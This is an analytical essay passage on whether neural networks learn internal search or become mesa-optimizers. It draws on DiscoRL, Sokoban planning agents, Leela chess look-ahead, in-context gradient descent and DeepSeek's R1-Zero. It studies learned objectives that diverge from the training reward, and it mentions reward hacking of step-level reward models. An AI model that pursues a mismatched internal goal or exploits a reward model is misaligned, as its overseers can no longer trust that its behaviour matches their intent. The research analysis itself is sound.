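In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind replaced the one-line loss with a neural network. In their method, DiscoRL, an agent network plays a game. A "meta-network" takes in a short stretch of that play, including the rewards and the agent's outputs, and produces targets for what the agent should have output. Gradient descent then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Besides choosing moves, the agent makes some predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance, so the discovery process can find a use for them.

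The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, the computer works out how a small change in the meta-network's weights η would alter the agent's weights θ after training, and how that would alter the reward *J*:

∂*J*/∂η ≈ average of (∂θ/∂η) · (∂*J*/∂θ)

This is called a meta-gradient. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shares one meta-network and contributes to the average. After discovery, engineers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

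The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, its interquartile mean score on Atari, which averages the middle half of the normalized scores, was 13.86. That beat every hand-designed rule published before it. The results on other games are more convincing, because the discovery process hadn't used them. Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and would have placed third in a 2021 competition in the complicated dungeon game NetHack.

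The search for a second rule, Disco103, used 103 environments and ran for 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips. Disco103 was about as good as the first rule on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the article's main comparison. Oh and colleagues found that the rules improved with more experience and as the environments became more numerous, varied and complex. In that respect, DiscoRL is the kind of method Sutton recommends.

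### Whether Byrnes's reply survives

Disco103 contains 754,778 adjustable numbers, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's version of the rule for another software library. Even if only one bit of each number mattered, the rule would contain more than 7,000 times as much information as Byrnes estimates for the evolved loss.

Byrnes had argued that an outer search is too slow to supply much information. That is a reasonable worry about evolutionary search, which gets one score for each program it tests, but a meta-gradient shows which way to adjust every weight in the rule at once. Byrnes also expected people to design AGI's learning algorithm, partly because they had directly invented every well-known one so far. DiscoRL is now one strong exception, but the pattern still mostly holds.

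The point about legibility still partly holds. Researchers who studied the rule found that its predictions often spike before large rewards and carry information about how random the agent's later choices will be. They also found that predictions about later moments affect the current targets, as they do in TD learning. But nobody can yet say what each prediction means or write the rule on one line.

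Byrnes's observation about the surrounding program holds up best. According to the same notes, people still designed the agent's architecture, the form of its updates and the procedure that trains the meta-network. The released code, Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), keeps the discovered rule in a folder alongside two hand-written kinds, actor-critic and policy gradient, and the same agent program can use any of them. Automated discovery now supplies a much larger part of the program than it did in 2021, but people still decide which part. They also know that this part is a reinforcement learning rule, so it is not the unrecognizable algorithm that Byrnes thought unlikely.

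### Tests and successors in 2026

Disco103 has had mixed results outside DeepMind. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents for 4 million steps on six human-designed tasks. DQN did better on four, including a spacecraft landing task, where it averaged 188 points to Disco103's 94. Disco103 did better on the other two, including the Atari game Qbert, where it scored 874 points to DQN's 409. These agents were far smaller than DeepMind's and received the Atari games' memory contents instead of the screen image, so the test is weak evidence of performance at full scale. Gaspard also discovered a new rule using 16 randomly generated games. This rule improved on its untrained starting point in every test but did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks.

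In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on teamwork, which had not been used in discovering it. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained by a standard hand-written method scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners.

Other researchers now have language models rewrite the code of existing algorithms. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a model change up to five components of a working reinforcement learning program, and performance improved in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The gain depended heavily on the starting program. On nine simulated movement tasks, the median gain was 20.1 percent over their own standard implementation but only 2.6 percent over strong open-source code.

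*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to GRPO, an algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. The search tested 63 variants on mathematics problems, and the best raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the search used that same score to select variants. The base model, the training pipeline and settings such as the learning rate stayed fixed.

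This agrees with *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared discovery methods and found that language models can discover effective algorithms in few attempts if they start from a good one. Even the search that produced Lion, a rule for updating weights, began with hand-written rules and had to evaluate 30,000 functions in a single run. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) praises Lion as compact and readable, but warns that a rule discovered on small models needs careful checking before anyone relies on it for large ones.

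Automated searches have replaced some parts of hand-written learning algorithms, including a very important part in DiscoRL's case. For learning procedures, this supports the inference's second premise, that training keeps taking over engineers' work. It gives weaker support to the claim that training will take over planning too, because none of these projects was designed to discover a planning algorithm.

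### Training rules, networks that learn and networks that search

Suppose a company wants a network that can find its way through mazes. It could use the training rule Disco103 to help adjust the network's weights over millions of steps, then freeze the weights and stop using the rule. Although Disco103 is itself a product of training, it belongs to the outer level here because it does the job of a hand-written loss. The finished network might plan a route or just follow the left-hand wall, and knowing that a computer discovered the training rule doesn't help us tell which.

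The company could instead train a recurrent network on thousands of different mazes, in the style of RL². In a new maze the weights would stay fixed, but the network's activations would store the dead ends it had found, so it would do better on its second attempt. The learning algorithm it uses in the new maze is at the inner level. Co-Reyes and colleagues also note that the weights of such a network suit one kind of environment and may not work with inputs of another size, whereas a discovered loss can train agents whose networks have many different shapes.

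A network that searches would compare possible routes before moving, but it might learn nothing in the process. Given a map, it could work out the same route on every visit and keep no record of it.

A discovered training rule is therefore not evidence that the networks it trains are mesa-optimizers. Learning at run time is more relevant, because it shows that training can put a general procedure into the weights, and that procedure might be a search. Hubinger and colleagues count a network as a mesa-optimizer only if it searches for outputs that score well on an objective of its own.

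Some systems combine these features. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes DUOS, an agent for repeated games in which a frozen network adjusts the weights of a smaller one after every match, even in deployment. DUOS as a whole learns while it runs, but engineers arranged for one network to edit the other, and neither has to compare possible moves to perform its function. Luo and Li point out that an agent can keep learning under a discovered rule after the rule is frozen.

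A meta-network might also search for good targets before it produces them, but researchers would have to examine its own computation to find out.

As with the chess networks, good scores do not show whether the agents search. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so looking ahead helps. Agents trained with Disco103 scored nearly as well there as MuZero, which has a built-in tree search, but they have no search code and draw each move from the probabilities their network outputs.

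## Evidence from networks that play games

In the comments on his 2021 post about evolution, Byrnes raised a doubt that experiments can test. He imagined that nobody had thought of tree search, and that a programmer trained a network with nothing like it built in. The network would have to learn tree search in its weights, and Byrnes found it hard to picture this working well. His example was a plain LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that stores a list of numbers and learns when to overwrite them. A tree search plays through part of an imaginary game, keeps track of its place, then goes back and tries something else. Byrnes thought an LSTM performs the wrong kind of operations for this, and that anything equivalent it learned would be orders of magnitude less efficient.

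Byrnes's argument implies that a plain LSTM trained on a game that rewards planning should not learn an efficient search. He expected the reply that people would use a better architecture, and he welcomed it, because that would be another case of people designing the learning algorithm.

Games are a good place to test whether networks learn to search, because researchers can leave out all search code and check every move. But a network can play well, and even represent its own future moves, without being a mesa-optimizer. For each result, it therefore helps to ask whether the network compares candidate moves or plans, whether it represents an objective that it uses to compare them, and whether the same machinery would work for a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires the comparison and the objective, but not the flexibility about goals that Wentworth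 expects of a general-purpose search.

### A Sokoban player with no search code

In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target square and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), two years before Byrnes's comment. The network received rewards for placing boxes, but its designers gave it no model of what its actions would do and no planning code. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of levels that weren't in its training data.

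The network is a modified LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. At each update, a square's numbers change according to the numbers on nearby squares. The best-known version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It also carries its memory over to the next move, so it can continue a computation it has already begun.

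Guez and colleagues also tried flat LSTMs, whose memory has no board layout, and these did much worse. After 20 million steps, they solved 5 percent of levels, while the board-shaped network solved 80 percent. After a billion steps, the flat LSTMs solved 74 percent. In a separate test, the experimenters gave trained networks up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which their actions had no effect. The board-shaped networks then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels, but a flat LSTM did not improve.

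These results fit Byrnes's prediction fairly well, but they don't prove it. A network could search and still gain nothing from extra time, and these tests measured only behavior. The flat LSTM also beat two networks whose designers had built in the structure of a planning algorithm. Those two solved 57 and 56 percent of levels.

Guez and colleagues stress that the successful architecture uses only standard components and does not mirror any particular planning algorithm. But it suits Sokoban, because a push affects only neighboring squares and the network's updates are also local. Running the same layers repeatedly also supplies the loop that an ordinary network lacks, and the lack of that loop was a major weakness of the compression argument. The designers therefore provided an architecture well suited to planning, but training had to find the procedure. The repeats within each move were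 not essential. A network with nine separate layers learned more slowly but eventually solved 94 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5 percent for the version that repeats three layers.

Built-in search still solved more levels when it had much more computation. The nine-layer network solved 80 percent of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent in ten hours. Sutton would expect this result at the outer level.

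### Reading and changing the plan

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behavior. Later researchers looked inside networks of the same design using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. A probe given only the numbers the network stored at one square did far better than a probe given the same square of the board itself.

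The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, an early plan followed a blocked route and was then replaced by a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate as the computation continued.

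A probe can read information that a network never uses, so the experimenters also edited the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The experimenters changed the network's memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as part of the plan. With edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 percent of the walking tests and 80.6 percent of the pushing tests. Edits of similar size based on random probes succeeded in 27.8 percent of the walking tests and 4.1 percent of the pushing tests.

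In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran harder tests on standard levels. Their probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Edits to the plan had the intended effect in only 49.3 percent of cases. Many edits failed where the new push would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the test required success in only one of the three alternative directions.

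Six extra thinking steps raised this network's success rate by 4.7 percent. They helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where pushing the first box onto a target too early blocks the others. The network had also learned to gain thinking time by walking in a circle, which it often did before touching a box, though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the experimenters gave it six thinking steps without penalty at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

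### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

All this shows that the network has a plan and uses it, but it could do so without choosing among several plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. Their probes found no value attached to each plan, and the thinking time the network needed for a level did not correlate with the number of positions that A* would explore.

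A year later, several of the same researchers worked out much of the algorithm from the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that particular numbers in the memory for each square stand for statements such as "a box on this square will move right". Clearing these numbers cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for clearing the rest of the memory.

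The weights start paths at boxes and targets and extend them one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can form. When two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, and one prevailed within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

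This is much more like the road-map search that marks outward from both ends than like a chess program's tree search. It also answers the question about candidates better than the 2024 paper could, because the network holds alternatives and selects among them, at least locally.

Taufeeque and colleagues say this settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their view, the path values work like an internal estimate of how good each action is. Targets feed positive values into paths, and obstacles feed negative ones. The learned criterion differs slightly from the training reward. Training penalized the agent 0.1 per step, but the path values don't record path length. The agent usually takes short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

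The claim is reasonable if a criterion spread across many weights counts as an explicitly represented objective. Each path's strength depends on whether it can link a box to a target, and a stronger path displaces a weaker one. A stricter reader could object that the network never seems to score complete plans by their outcomes, and that the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets is built into how paths start and grow. Hubinger and colleagues' definition was not written for such a case, and I don't expect it to settle the question.

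There is little evidence on whether the agent can use its planning procedure for other goals. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped the agent, which was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solve a 40-by-40 level, so the procedure is not tied to one size of puzzle. But the edits in these experiments changed only the agent's route or its next move, and in Bush and colleagues' tests an edit counted as a success only if the boxes still ended up on the targets. An agent that could use the same procedure to keep boxes away from targets would be much closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search.

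The result only partly supports Byrnes's view. As he expected, the plain LSTM struggled, and the improvement came from a better human-designed architecture. But training did produce a planner that no one had programmed, and it is not hopelessly inefficient. The network rivals MuZero with only 1.29 million weights. Training found a procedure that suited the network's operations, so the network didn't have to imitate a tree search with unsuitable ones. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without this recurrent design, and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

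### Chess "without search"

Ruoss and colleagues originally called their chess paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The title, like the label "searchless", describes only the code around the network, though it is easy to read as a claim about the network's weights.

Search played a large part in the network's training. The network learned from 15.3 billion scores produced by Stockfish, a conventional chess program that uses search. Producing them took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of computing on a single processor. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by developers of Leela, describes the project as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

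The finished program also compares candidates, in a loop that scores each legal move by an explicit objective, the estimated chance of winning. It can be adapted to another goal too, because an engineer could change one line to make it pick the move with the lowest score. A program described as "without search" therefore passes all three tests, but it does so at the outer level, in code that people wrote. Strong play can't show whether the weights also pass them. This is true even for BT4, a newer Leela network that, according to Lin and colleagues, used a single forward pass per move and won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100.

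### Look-ahead inside Leela

The best evidence about the inner level in chess comes from an earlier Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at each one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single best line, which includes at least the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. In one example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn takes it, then gives checkmate with a rook.

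The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original position. If the network looks ahead, the square where the follow-up move will land should affect its choice of first move, and it did. On average, replacing that square's activations in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

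Jenner and colleagues then found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its 4,096 connections to zero did at least as much damage as lowering a probability from 50 to 18 percent. A probe could also identify the follow-up with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

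This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves. But Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time. They say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles in which the network was nearly evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is the expected result if the later consequences of both lines affect the choice, and it is the best evidence so far that the network compares candidate moves. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal at that distance was weak.

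But the mechanism seems rather specialized. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When the three moves land on three different squares, no single head has a large effect. The original experiment also overrepresented sacrifices. The first move and the reply landed on the same square in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before selection. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

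### When look-ahead loses

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether this look-ahead determines the network's move. After each layer, they read off the move the network would make if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the last one. The look-ahead still worked normally in these puzzles. The network represented future moves, and these affected the odds of the correct first move, but the last layers favored a safer move.

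More than 87 percent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced its preference for safety, it solved 71.7 percent of them. On the same positions, the tree search that generates Leela's training data put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, so the training target does not explain the network's mistakes. More likely, caution works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is a mistake.

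*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia, a network that imitates human players and can play at different skill levels with the same weights. It reports that the layers that matter most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, lie deeper at higher skill settings. But deeper processing need not be look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues use the knight fork as an example of something a network could recognize from the current position alone.

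### Why look-ahead is not enough

A network can represent a future move without having chosen it from alternatives. Someone reciting a poem from memory has the next line in mind without comparing it with others. Leela's network could have learned many short tactical sequences and recognized which one fits the position. Cruz's experiment with two lines of play makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but two remembered sequences could also compete.

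Even when a model writes out a plan, that plan may not produce its move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play on a three-by-three board. In one position with one O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, but it still chose an optimal move.

The evidence for an internal objective is weaker than the evidence for comparison. Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win, and the built-in tree search uses it to judge positions. But nobody has shown that look-ahead inside a single pass uses such an estimate to choose between lines. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97 percent of the puzzles where the network rejected the correct move, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's own choice. The network could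 identify the better position when given each one as input, but it did not choose its move accordingly. A mesa-optimizer may search badly, or other mechanisms may interfere with its search, so these failures don't rule one out. They do show that finding look-ahead doesn't by itself identify the rule that selects the output.

These experiments also do not show that Leela's look-ahead would work for another goal. Every training game had the same goal, and Cruz suggests testing modified versions of chess. If the same attention heads, with little or no retraining, helped a network play a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, that would be much better evidence of a general search.

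Leela's training also limits what the chess results can show about the bridge premise. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the recorded results of tree searches by an earlier model, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the newer BT4 network's training in the same way. Like AlphaZero's network, both could match the search results without copying the search procedure, but engineers had already used search to produce those results. The Sokoban agent learned only from rewards, so it is better evidence that training can produce a planner without a search to imitate.

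## Evidence from language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. In a chain of thought, the model also takes its earlier text as input, so it can use thousands of passes on a hard problem. Learned search could arise within a single pass or across a chain of thought, and the evidence is much stronger for search across a chain of thought.

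### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

A language model can often solve a problem after reading a few similar worked examples in its prompt, even though its weights don't change. This ability, called in-context learning, impressed Gwern in GPT-3. One theory is that transformers do it by running gradient descent inside the forward pass. The theory's main source, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), uses Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimizer" for the learned procedure.

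The idea is easiest to follow with simple linear regression. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) in which every y is the same unknown multiple *w* of its x. A new number x* follows, and the network has to predict its partner. A learner could start from *w* = 0 and measure its squared error on the examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

At *w* = 0 the slope of L is −Σ xᵢyᵢ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives

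w₁ = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

and the prediction for the new number is

w₁·x* = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x*)

A simplified attention layer computes this kind of sum. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. The current position supplies a "query", and each earlier position supplies a "key" and a "value". The layer multiplies the query by each key, weights the corresponding value by the result, and adds up the weighted values. If the query is x*, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the yᵢ multiplied by η, the output is the prediction after one step of gradient descent, and the network does not need to represent *w* explicitly to produce it.

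With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new number 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives *w* = 1 and a prediction of 3, when the right answer is 6. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5 and a third to 5.25. In this example, each further step halves the error. A deeper transformer can perform more steps of this kind. In the version von Oswald and colleagues propose for deep networks, successive layers also transform the inputs to speed up the descent.

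To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. In the simplest task, each item was a linear transformation of the one before, plus some noise. Each sequence used a new transformation, so memorizing one didn't help. A network with a single simplified attention layer learned the one-step algorithm almost exactly. In a six-layer network, the weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. The predictions of standard seven-layer transformers improved over a sequence almost exactly as those from seven steps of the proposed algorithm would. Their first layers learned to pair each item with the previous one, which supplies the examples that the later layers need.

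The same networks could also solve regression problems without retraining, though not optimally. They had learned to pair every item with the next, so they treated each answer as if it helped predict the unrelated question after it.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) also proves that a very simple network, a one-layer linear transformer, learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first items of its training sequences follow a suitable distribution. But the learned algorithm recovers the true pattern only under a stricter condition, so a network can learn an optimization algorithm that works badly.

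### Learning rather than search

Ordinary gradient descent counts as a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but the learned version fits that definition less well, judging by the three questions put to the game-playing networks. A single step from a fixed starting point is a sum of products. It compares no candidates, and it resembles Gauss-Jordan elimination more than A*. Several steps look more like a search, because each one improves on the last. The squared error determines the form of the calculation, but the network computes only the gradient of the error, not the error itself. There is also no obvious way to give the procedure another goal. Its objective is accurate prediction, which is also what the programmers trained it for, so it doesn't have the mismatched goals that make mesa-optimizers worrying.

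In Sutton's terms, these networks learned to learn. This supports Clune's forecast that training would take over the design of learning algorithms. It supports the forecast more directly than DiscoRL does, because the learning algorithm is in the weights of the network that uses it.

However, von Oswald and colleagues then moved the job back to the outer level by building into the architecture a "mesa-layer" that solves the regression problem exactly in one step. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers. A defender of the bitter lesson could reply that the researchers already knew what their tasks required, and that such a layer might lose its advantage on real text, for which they report only preliminary results.

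The theory is also weakest for real text. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences differ greatly from language, since they consist of continuous numbers and lack its deep hierarchical structure. Regression was close to the best possible method for those sequences, which would explain why training found it, but nobody has shown that it is close to the best method for predicting English.

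There is good evidence that language models use a different mechanism, the induction head. It finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and predicts whatever came next there. For example, it lets a model that has read "Anna Petrov" once predict "Petrov" after the next "Anna". This is closer to looking something up than to optimizing. In both explanations, the network first links each item to the one before it. They differ in what later layers do with these pairs.

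The order of the examples provides another test. A single gradient step sums the contributions of all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Language models often change their answers when someone reorders the examples in a prompt, which a single step can't explain. A procedure with several steps, in a network that reads from left to right, could depend on the order, so this evidence counts against only the simplest form of the theory.

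### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A line of rhyming verse has to make sense and end on the right sound. A language model could improvise until the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write toward it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model whose components, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the activity of the original model.

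In their main example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and the model writes a second line that ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They affected the final word and some of the words before it, such as the "like" that introduces a comparison with a rabbit. When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model prepared for "habit" instead. Similar changes elsewhere in the text did not affect the rhyme.

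Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70 percent of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote about a lone white rabbit with one injection and a green meadow with the other. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

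"Rabbit" and "habit" are alternatives, which is weak evidence that the model compares options. Any network that predicts words gives several candidates different strengths, and nobody has shown that this one imagines complete lines and scores them. The experiment gives stronger evidence on whether the same machinery can serve another goal, because the model wrote sensibly toward "green" even where "green" rhymed with nothing. Something in this model acts like a slot that holds one word for one line, although Belrose and Pope doubted that networks have a slot for goals. This is compatible with Millidge's argument about the resources flexibility requires, since every poem needs a different rhyme and flexibility is therefore worth those resources here.

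Later studies extended the work to more models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* applies simpler techniques to many models and finds that steering a model's internal activity can change the rhyme it produces or its answer to a question. This shows that a model can follow a plan someone has inserted, but the model might seldom make such plans itself.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities in three families of open-weight models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Using probes, they could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced the activity at that point, only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. The other models carried information about the rhyme without using it there. Probes alone can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, which is why they were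 also insufficient in Sokoban.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if one of its representations helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering brings out more planning, and the amount increases with model size. That trend favors the inference, but choosing a word one line early is much less than a general search over plans.

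### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought supplies the loop that a single pass lacks, and the text stores the results so far. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company's model of the same name wrote an average of 8,793 tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics contests. The model wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. The example network in Vendrov's fixed-budget argument had 50 sequential steps. If it wrote 8,793 tokens before answering, it would have about 440,000. However, the extra steps only make room for search, which the network still has to learn in training.

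The clearest evidence that training can do so comes from an earlier version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers started with a model trained mainly to predict text and applied only reinforcement learning. For each question, the computer sampled 16 responses and gave each a reward *r* for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. It then compared each response with its group:

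Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format, and four of them are correct and earn one extra point. The score *A* is then about 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive scores more likely, including any false starts before the answer, and the tokens of the others less likely. The model gets no reward specifically for checking a step or changing course.

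R1-Zero learned to do both. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and its responses grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work and explored alternative solutions. At one stage, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one example, which the paper calls an "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and starts again from the first line.

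### The tree search that DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek's researchers had also tried to build in Monte Carlo tree search, the search method AlphaZero uses. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from its published record, gives two reasons why they dropped it. First, text offers exponentially more continuations than a chess position offers moves. The researchers limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, but this could leave the model stuck with a solution that was better than similar ones, though not the best. Second, the search needed another model to judge unfinished solutions, and that model was hard to train. Without good judgments, the system couldn't keep improving by learning from its own searches.

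DeepSeek's researchers also tried using a model to reward each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether a given step was correct. They also say that such a reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits the reward model's mistakes. The imaginary hospital's lawsuit classifier had the same weakness.

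R1-Zero is the strongest case for applying the bitter lesson to what a network learns. Engineers tried to build in a search and gave up. Training then rewarded right answers, and the model learned to try an approach, examine it and go back if it failed. This learned search did what the built-in search was meant to do. Unlike AlphaZero's network, R1-Zero had no tree search to imitate.

A simple built-in method did far less for a model that had not learned to reason this way. Taking the most common of 64 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o raised its AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent with a single answer. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the gap to the inability of independent samples to build on one another. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of backtracking.

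*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out that DeepSeek places the failed attempts early in the project but does not say whether they came before R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers also caution that their failures do not prove such methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since returned to using Monte Carlo tree search in reinforcement learning for language models. It treats 256 tokens as one move, so a budget of 16,384 tokens allows about 64 moves in sequence. Even DeepSeek-R1 benefits from some built-in help, since taking the most common of many answers raises its AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent.

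### What the objector can say about R1

An objector can accept these results and still deny that they follow from Sutton's essay. DeepSeek's researchers learned by experiment which kind of search worked, and the essay would have been a poor guide. Someone who applied the history of chess directly to language models might well have chosen tree search. If tree search had worked, that too would have looked like support for the bitter lesson.

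Chain of thought fits easily into the outer level. In the lecture *Inference methods for deep learning*, Isola (2024) quotes Sutton on the two methods that scale, then lists chain of thought as a search method alongside Monte Carlo tree search and best-of-*N* sampling. On that view, chain of thought is one more technique for engineers to choose.

Engineers wrote the code that feeds each token back to R1-Zero, and they set the maximum length of a response. But the weights determine which approach to try and when to abandon it, and nobody programmed those decisions. Like the Sokoban network's planning, R1-Zero's backtracking is learned but depends on a loop that engineers supplied.

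The objector can add that this search runs through written text. Each pass might only predict what a careful mathematician would write next, and researchers who examined any one pass might find no search. This is a good reply to anyone who expected a search within a single pass, but a less convincing reason to say that the model doesn't search, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns what the whole system does. When the model tests a proposed solution against the conditions of a problem, it also comes closer to using an explicit objective than anything researchers have found in Leela's look-ahead. The prompt sets the model's goal, so the same weights can work on an equation or a program.

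It is less clear where the backtracking came from. The original model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code and, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, a significant amount of reasoning. Some web pages in it also contained answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

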